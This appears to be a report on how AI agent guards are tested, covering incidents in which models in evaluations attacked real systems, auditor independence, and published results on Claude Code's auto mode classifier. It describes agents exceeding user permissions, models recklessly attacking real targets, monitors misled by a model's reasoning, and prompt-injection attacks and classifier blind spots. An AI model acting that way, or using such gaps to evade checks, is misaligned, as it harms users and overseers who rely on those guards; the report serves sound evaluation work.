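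The large search was incomplete too, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no further case as serious.

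Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models were biased towards that belief and reckless about the consequences. A buyer should therefore treat an early incident report as provisional and keep the logs.

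Anthropic now asks that, before every evaluation, outside testers verify that the test environment is isolated and have the model try to escape it under close supervision. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, since a model may look for another target if its own is offline. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

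The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the malicious package because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. A record of network connections is less likely to be distorted by what the model says. The test also shouldn't depend on the guard being tested for containment. Anthropic calculated that the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, which makes them useful only as a second layer.

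Testing the office agent is less dangerous than asking a model to break into a company, but similar mistakes could still do harm. An invented customer's email address may belong to a real person, and a test refund may move real money if someone has connected the wrong payment account. The team needs a dummy provider account, addresses that work only inside the test, and a network that blocks all other connections.

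### Records and later faults

Some faults are discovered only after the final report. According to a 2026 commentary in the trade publication SC Media, OpenAI had also disclosed a test with Irregular in which a supposedly isolated model attacked a real site with the same name as its target. Irregular traced its clients' incidents to one underlying issue, so a fault that one client noticed could matter to another. The commentary says the issue was in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. A record of which runs used which environment would help to resolve such discrepancies.

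SC Media suggests a dated record for every run. The table adapts its list to a guard.

| Record | What the buyer can establish later |
|---|---|
| Versions of the guard, the test software, the agent's model and any judging model | Whether a newly discovered fault affects this run |
| Settings of the guard and sandbox, including any protection switched off | Which arrangement the result describes |
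| Network access, measured from inside the environment | Whether the agent could reach real systems |
| Permitted targets, with proof of where each name leads | Whom the test might have affected |
| Full log of prompts, tool calls, guard decisions, results and times | Whether the team scored the run correctly |
| Whether other clients used the same environment | Whether a fault in their tests matters here |

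The network record has to come from a measurement. A copy of the intended settings would have shown Anthropic's runs as offline.

The contract should also require the team to tell the buyer about any serious fault in an environment or program used in the buyer's test, even if the fault appeared in another client's test. SC Media adds a right to have the team check all the buyer's past runs for the fault. Both duties depend on how long the team keeps its records. Anthropic found the January incident in August, at least six months later, so a team that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have found it. Removing real customers' names before the test also makes it easier to justify keeping the logs for a long time.

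### A specification for the office agent's guard

The following order is for a test of the furniture shop's guard. The numbers are illustrative, and a guard that controls larger payments would need a bigger budget.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without a manager's approval, the agent cannot refund more than €100 in total on one order or pay any card except the one used for the purchase. Of smaller refunds that the order record does not justify, the guard stops at least nine in ten. |
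| Scope | The whole product in its default settings, including the refund tool, file editor, spreadsheet and nightly payout. Staff who log in to the provider themselves are out of scope. |
| Attacker | Can write any email or document the agent reads. Cannot log in as staff. |
| Access | Three days as an ordinary customer, then source code, settings and logs. |
| Budget | 25 person-days: 2 for setup and isolation checks, 1 for a copy with five planted defects, 14 for open-ended search, 3 for the fixed sets and 5 for the retest. The search includes the three days without code and may use up to 20,000 automated attempts. |
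| Fixed sets | 300 unjustified refunds, written by the team, and 1,000 permitted calls, supplied by the shop with names removed. The team keeps both, plus an equal reserve for the retest. Two people label each case before the guard sees it. |
| Containment | Dummy payment account and addresses, with all other connections blocked. The team tests the isolation before every batch, and a live monitor can stop a run. |
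| Scoring | The provider's statement after the nightly payout decides whether money moved. The team rates severity on the agreed scale and counts root causes separately from variants. |
| The test is valid if | The team finds at least four of the five planted defects, uses all its search days and delivers complete logs, and the maker can replay every finding. |
| The guard passes if | No known root cause still breaks either absolute limit, the guard lets through at most 20 of the 300 unjustified refunds, and it stops at most 30 of the 1,000 permitted calls. |
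| Retest | Within 60 days of the report, with new variants of every attack and the reserve sets. |
| Afterwards | The team keeps all records for two years, reports faults it discovers later, and checks past runs on request. The shop receives the same report as the maker. |

The limit is 20 misses, although one in ten of 300 would be 30. A guard that really missed one in ten such refunds would pass more than half the time with a limit of 30, but only about 3% of the time with a limit of 20. This assumes the cases are independent, so the team shouldn't fill the set with 300 versions of the same story about a broken lamp.

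## What an assessor's independence changes

The furniture shop will receive the outside team's report, but the guard's maker chose the team and paid it. Whether the shop should worry about that depends on what the maker could influence. An assessor can be free of the maker in one respect and depend on it in another, so it helps to ask five questions about any test:

- Who selects the assessor? A maker that does the selecting can avoid firms known for embarrassing their clients.
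- Who pays? A firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to keep the client happy.
- Who sets the scope? If the spreadsheet isn't on the list, the testers may never open it.
- Who controls access? Without the guard's log, testers may be unable to tell why an attack failed.
- Who may publish? The shop can't act on a finding it never hears about.

Within a single test, an assessor is often independent in some ways but not others. METR reviewed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the review covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and Anthropic could edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text.

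The table gives the usual answers for each arrangement. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for a time.

| Arrangement | Selects | Pays | Sets the scope | Controls access | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Commissioned test | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | Usually the maker |
| Test ordered by a customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Maker, beyond what any customer gets | Customer, if its licence allows |
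| Embedded evaluators paid by the maker | Maker | Maker | Both negotiate | Maker | Both negotiate |
| Embedded evaluators with their own funding | Both agree | Evaluators' funder | Both negotiate | Maker | Both negotiate |
| Outsiders without cooperation | Themselves | Their funder | Themselves | Nobody; they use the ordinary product | Themselves |
| Auditors assigned by an authority | Authority | Common fund | Regulations | Regulations | Authority |

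Personal ties don't fit into any of these columns. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that free use of AI companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships there. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations, and a buyer who insisted on testers without them might get people who don't know how agents work.

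### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

People who want independent testing usually argue that testers who hope for more work from a client will try not to upset the client. Evidence for this is hard to get, because showing that an audit was too lenient requires knowing what an honest one would have found. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) were able to find this out for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

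Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards like those people now propose for AI testing. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

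The trial covered 473 factories around the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
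- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these as well, so the researchers could compare reports with back-checks under both systems.

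Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors also placed 73% of the readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. For all the pollutants together, the researchers measured how much the auditors overstated compliance:

false compliance = share of readings within the limit according to auditors − share within the limit according to back-checks

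False compliance was about 28.8 percentage points under the old system (84.5% − 55.7%). Under the new system it fell by 23.4 points, or about 80%, to roughly five points.

The new system doesn't seem to have achieved this by attracting more honest firms. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and they reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't hired them than at factories that had. Factories in the new system then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it the most.

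Low fees may have been part of the problem. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by a research network, factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. A security firm that offers to test a guard for much less than the hours would cost deserves similar suspicion.

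### Would the same reform work for guards?

The maker of a guard usually picks and pays the tester, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. J-PAL considers it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted reforms in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues write that their findings may not apply to other sectors. There are several reasons to take the more cautious view for guards.

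The trial tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed or that central payment alone is enough. The researchers have non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, back-checks do little if factories can still shop around for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

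The package also changed only two of the five answers, who selected the auditor and who paid. Under both systems, regulations fixed what auditors measured, factories had to let them in, and the reports went to the regulator. A guard's maker may control the scope, access and publication as well. The trial provides no evidence about the effects of controlling those three, but a maker that can leave the spreadsheet out of the test could get a favorable result even from an honest tester.

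Guard tests are also harder to back-check. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, but two competent teams that search the same guard may find different bypasses. If the second team finds one that the first missed, the first may have been lazy, unlucky or less skilled at reading shell commands. A second team could rescore a random fifth of the fixed cases, which would catch invented or careless results. For the open-ended search, planted defects come closest to a back-check because someone knows in advance what the search should find.

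Finally, the Gujarat regulator could penalize factories, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of those in the sample. No comparable authority shuts down faulty guards, so an accurate report would have an effect only if customers acted on it, and they may never see it.

Random assignment might be practical, since Gujarat did it with 42 audit firms in the first year. It would be harder with AI evaluators because they specialise, whereas those firms all did the same job. A group that studies biological risks, for example, can't easily take over a test of refund limits.

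The trial suggests that the hope of repeat business can badly distort auditors' reports, even when the auditors hold certificates and risk losing them. In guard testing, the distortion seems more likely to come from a narrow scope or from testing that stops early than from invented data, but nobody has measured its size.

### What the maker's control is good for

A maker that orders its own test can give the testers source code, real traffic and a chance to retest repairs within days. Outside testers who have to request these things often wait. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five working days with the model GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received only four and had to narrow its assessment. According to *AEF-1*, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, testers often need 20 working days or more.

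Confidentiality is another advantage. A detailed account of an unrepaired bypass would help attackers, so the maker may share more with people who can't publish it. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how OpenAI handled these concerns in the summer of 2026, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

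Most of these advantages come from cooperation with the maker, and outsiders can share them if the contract is generous. Outsiders can also start from the maker's work instead of repeating all of it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that apply independent methods from confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check how the developer ran its own test and whether its conclusions follow. For the shop's guard, a confirmatory assessor might rerun some of the 300 unjustified refunds, read the logs and recalculate the miss rate. This takes little work and would catch the scoring errors described earlier. But an assessor who only repeats the maker's cases will not try the spreadsheet, which the maker also left out.

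### What independence adds

Outsiders are less likely to share the blind spots of the people who built the guard. OpenAI says it sets up independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods.

METR and Redwood's exercise suggests that outside testing can be useful. In three weeks, their researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and a possible way around the restrictions on Codex. It's less clear whether their independence mattered, since a paid team with the same access might have found the same flaws. New ideas come from having a different background, and a maker can hire testers who have one.

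A maker can't easily hire testers who have no stake in the result. If the search has found nothing after ten days, a team that wants to please the client can stop and call the guard sound. It can also classify a doubtful case as out of scope or rate a serious flaw as minor. A contract with fixed hours and a written severity scale prevents some of this, but someone still has to judge the cases it doesn't cover.

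An assessor's freedom to publish matters most to people who didn't order the test. Without it, they can't know whether the maker has published only the best of several results. If a flawed guard has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the results don't affect each other, its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The maker and the assessor can remove this problem by agreeing before the test that the results will be published whatever they are, provided that the maker can't quietly order other tests without such an agreement.

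The summer exercise shows how publication terms can let a company learn much more from an assessment than its customers do. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

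### Independent testers who learn little

A consumer group might pay for its own test of the office agent, choose its own methods and be free to publish whatever it finds. If the maker refuses to cooperate, the group can only send emails to the shop, with the shop's permission. It might send 200 emails asking for improper refunds and receive no money.

How reassuring that is depends on what happened to the emails. In the example at the start of this report, the agent ignored 150 of 200 such attempts, so only 50 reached the guard. A guard that misses one forbidden refund in 20 would have about an 8% chance of stopping all 50 (0.95⁵⁰), but well under a 0.01% chance of stopping all 200 if they had all reached it. The group has no log, so it doesn't know which situation it is in. A manager may have rejected every refund by hand while the guard did nothing useful.

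Poor access also makes successful attacks harder to interpret. If four emails do produce refunds, the group has proved that the system failed, but it can't tell whether it found four root causes or one, or whether the guard allowed the refunds or never received them. OpenAI says a claim about a safeguard's strength should come with the safeguard's configuration, the attack method and the permitted effort, among other details. The consumer group can report its own methods and effort but has to guess at the configuration.

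Assessors can be as short of time as they are of documents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

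A commissioned test with full access is probably a better choice than an independent one by email for finding and repairing flaws. The independent test is more useful for checking a claim the maker has advertised, because one reproducible failure can disprove a claim that a limit is absolute, even if the tester has no source code.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Embedded evaluation is supposed to combine deep access with independence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical but broadly welcoming blog post.

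| Assessor and subject | Terms | Bearing on guards |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports | Partial, through the safeguards meant to detect such behaviour |
| Goodfire: what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | None directly |
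| METR, first assessment: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access | Indirect, since it may reveal behaviour that monitors missed |
| METR, second assessment: OpenAI's monitors | The two sides had not agreed the scope | The closest of the five |
| Transluce: the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only internally | None directly |

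A monitor that watches an agent's actions does much the same job as a guard, although it may raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. METR's second assessment is therefore the one that people who rely on OpenAI's guards should look out for. They would still need to check that it covers the guard they use, because a test of the monitors inside OpenAI could leave out the reviewer that approves a customer's commands in Codex.

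Critics doubt that the arrangements should be called independent. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and can choose which employees they talk to. The magazine notes that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it isn't neutral, but much of its report comes from the published terms. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo can see training code and data, but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

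Some of these limits are reasonable, since a company that lets outsiders read its code will want to know who they are. The limit on whom Apollo may talk to is more worrying, because an employee who has noticed a problem may not be on the list. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals weaken its conclusions and report when OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

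thezvi's most important objection concerns scope. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. These are pilots, and later ones may go further, but they don't yet amount to an employee's access.

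### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators are to follow models through training, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

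Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture promises more access than OpenAI's pilots but is much weaker on financial independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluator unless someone else took over that choice.

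Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. If the evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, their colleagues might lose sales. NPR reports that Accenture and Anthropic didn't address this potential conflict in their press releases about the evaluation.

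More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of the announcement, asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the AI companies and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first condition. The second would be easy to meet but is weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator paid a flat fee can still hope to be hired again.

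None of this means that Accenture's staff will be dishonest, and they may find flaws that a more independent group with less access would miss. As with in-house tests, the conflict of interest matters mainly when they report no flaws. Using several evaluators would help, especially if some have independent funding. Anthropic was in talks with METR about such a role, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal with Accenture isn't exclusive.

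The work is to include "testing model safeguards", a phrase broad enough to cover Claude Code's auto mode but one that doesn't commit anyone to testing it. Several kinds of testers have already tested auto mode, and the next section compares their differing results.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November agreements partly as a way to keep this pledge.

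The accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' wider safety practices. A company could meet its commitment by having an auditor review how it trains and releases models, without anyone attacking the guard on its coding agent. The firm that makes the furniture shop's guard hasn't signed the accord.

Evaluators could have more bargaining power if the law required companies to use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can now almost dictate terms, and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. A law that covered only the largest models would still leave out many guards, because smaller companies also build agents and guards around models they buy.

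### Certification under AIUC-1

*AIUC-1*, a certification standard for companies that sell AI agents, comes much closer to covering guards. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must have safeguards that prevent tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or exceeding their intended scope. A runtime guard is an obvious way to meet this requirement.

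Under requirement D004, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, companies must also appoint expert third parties to evaluate tool calls for those same failures at least every three months. The supporting evidence should include records of the assessors' qualifications and independence, and a defined scope and method.

The company that wants the certificate appoints its own assessor. If it also made the guard and controls the scope, the quarterly test is a commissioned test, even if the assessor is independent in other respects. If it bought the guard, it is testing a supplier's product, which is better, but it still wants the certificate and so has little reason to hope that the testers find much.

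A second outside organisation may audit the company alongside the adversarial testing. For AIUC-1, BSI, a standards and certification body, audits the company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Such an audit can confirm that the company arranged a test and dealt with the findings, but it wouldn't reveal a route that the testers overlooked.

The standard is also young, and arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that it is a single small company's commercial initiative. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes that new certifications begin as claims and earn credibility through repeated scrutiny. In the meantime, the shop would do better to ask for the latest test report than to rely on the certificate. It should also check which version the testers attacked. If the maker releases an update every week and outsiders test the product every three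 months, they miss about a dozen versions between tests.

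## One guard tested by its maker, by paid firms and by outsiders

Anthropic, two outside firms and two university teams have tested auto mode, the guard in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The failure rates they published range from zero to 81%. The rates differ mostly because the tests counted different things, and understanding those differences requires some knowledge of how the guard works.

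### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the person who approves each action with a judging model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier doesn't review every call. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do calls that the user's own rules permit.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
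- The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, helper agents and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode sets aside the user's broadest permission rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one test command. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still let a destructive option through without review. Users can change a setting to send almost every shell command to the classifier, but this takes longer.

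The review has up to two stages. First the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and go ahead. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions to the agent, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions. When it finds something suspicious, it warns the agent but doesn't block anything.

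The classifier works from a list of rules written in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic, most of them don't apply if the user has asked for the exact action, but a general request isn't enough. A few hard rules apply whatever the user says, including one against sending data to outsiders.

These rules change over time. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions that auto mode blocks. Under the current guide, auto mode allows this by default in the repository the user is working in. A block that counted as correct in March could now count as a false block, even if the classifier's judgment hadn't changed.

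### What Anthropic does not promise

Anthropic says that auto mode reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The company built it mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks.

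According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic gave a security researcher a blunter answer. It reportedly called auto mode a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and said the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access control.

The hard rules come closest to an absolute guarantee. Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but the classifier can still fail to recognise that a command does this. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells administrators to write a fixed rule that applies before the call reaches the classifier. For most of what auto mode does, testers therefore have to measure how often it errs.

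### March 2026: Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published the first results itself. At the time, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic used three sets of cases to measure how much ordinary work auto mode would interrupt and how many dangerous actions it would let through.

| Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
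| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password the agent happened to find. The table shows that adding the second stage made the guard block fewer harmless calls but miss more overeager actions. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of them, while the full guard blocked about 40. Misses on the overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

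To its credit, Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". It may still be too low for actions that are new to the classifier, because the 52 cases weren't a held-out set: Anthropic had used them to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input. Like other incident records, they also leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

A 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52 actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't say so.

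Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls used to measure the false-block rate include file reads and project edits, which go ahead automatically. If they do, the classifier's own false-block rate is higher than 0.4%.

### April 2026: deliberately ambiguous requests

The second test came from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how auto mode handles requests when the user's goal is clear but the limits of the request are not. The researchers ran the ordinary product with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and the runs with auto mode cost only $16.09 in model use.

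They wrote 128 requests across four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each kind had 32 versions, which varied in how explicit the request was, how many targets it covered and how much damage a mistake could do. Requests to cancel a job ranged from naming the job to remarking that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Other people had jobs with similar names.

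For each request, a fixed policy determined which targets the agent could touch, based on the ticket number, owner and environment. Any action that affected something else counted as forbidden. The agent worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Forbidden and allowed | Forbidden and blocked | Permitted and blocked | Permitted and allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
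|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 | 27 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Edits to project files, not reviewed | 51 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All 253 | 115 | 27 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 93 file edits, or 36.8% of the actions, were outside the classifier's scope. In the test environment, files in the project folder recorded the state of the jobs, services and stored data, and the agent often edited one of these files when it couldn't find the command it expected. No attacker was involved, and the agent was using the tool at hand, not trying to evade the guard. Of the 78 misses in the task of deleting stored files, 49 came from such edits.

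This is a real failure of complete mediation, but its size depends on how the researchers built the environment. Many real clusters don't keep the state of their jobs in a file that a coding agent can edit. The gap matters more for projects whose files directly control servers or data, which Ji and colleagues give as examples. Six months later, edits inside the project still skipped the classifier in the version that another university team tested.

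The classifier also made errors on the 160 actions it did review. With the file edits included, it missed 94.4% of forbidden actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation and doesn't check whether the target belongs to the user, though they warn that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. Their suggestion fits the classifier's design, because the list of who owns which job appears in the agent's tool results, which the classifier doesn't read.

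These errors nearly cancelled out the guard's benefit. The agent safely finished 38 of the 128 tasks without auto mode and 42 with it. The improvement came from the service restarts, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised changes to production systems.

The study used one agent model and ran each request once. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed judgments would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

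### July 2026: two outside firms

Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot. According to the company's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the pilot was meant to develop a method for testing such monitors. The testers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agent sessions, used existing benchmarks, and ran attacks that weren't fixed in advance.

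Anthropic, which published the results in August, says Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and some recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command would destroy. Apollo retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The guard caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

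Anthropic's headline result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the held-out attacks with the ones Apollo had shared. If auto mode had at first missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, it would afterwards have caught six of those and newly missed about two others, leaving about eight misses. The improvement seems real, but Anthropic reports neither the number of attacks nor the false-block rate after the repair, so it isn't clear whether the guard became better at telling attacks from harmless actions or just blocked more. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were artificial and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

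Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, to test prompt injection, and again didn't see the cases in advance. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which planted instructions were meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud, and ran each ten times against every model. It used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code and, for comparison, version 0.144.5 of OpenAI's Codex.

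| Agent and model | Attack success rate with automatic review | Attack success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the zero mostly reflects the models' own resistance (the next section covers baselines like this one). The Codex row is better evidence about its guard, because many attacks succeeded without Auto-review, and Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of them.

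The comparison between the two companies calls for caution for three reasons. Trajectory Labs refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them in response to auto mode. It also connected the agents to a browser with its own software, which left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Finally, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

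Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI systems, responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley recounts that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was not among the 72 scenarios and succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

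### August 2026: the people whom auto mode replaces

None of these tests shows whether auto mode is better than asking the user. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

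The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the remaining counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change with the length of the session.

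The table also suggests that an inattentive approver adds little as a second check. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

People working on their own projects might be more careful, since these testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more alert than usual. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to the study. Users do object when a question seems worth considering, although plans may also contain more to object to.

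The study compares auto mode only with typical approvers, so it can't show how auto mode compares with careful ones. The commands were meant to be obvious, which should favour any guard that checks each one. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it showed a few commands 1,053 times in total, the result would be much weaker evidence about the classifier than 1,053 distinct cases.

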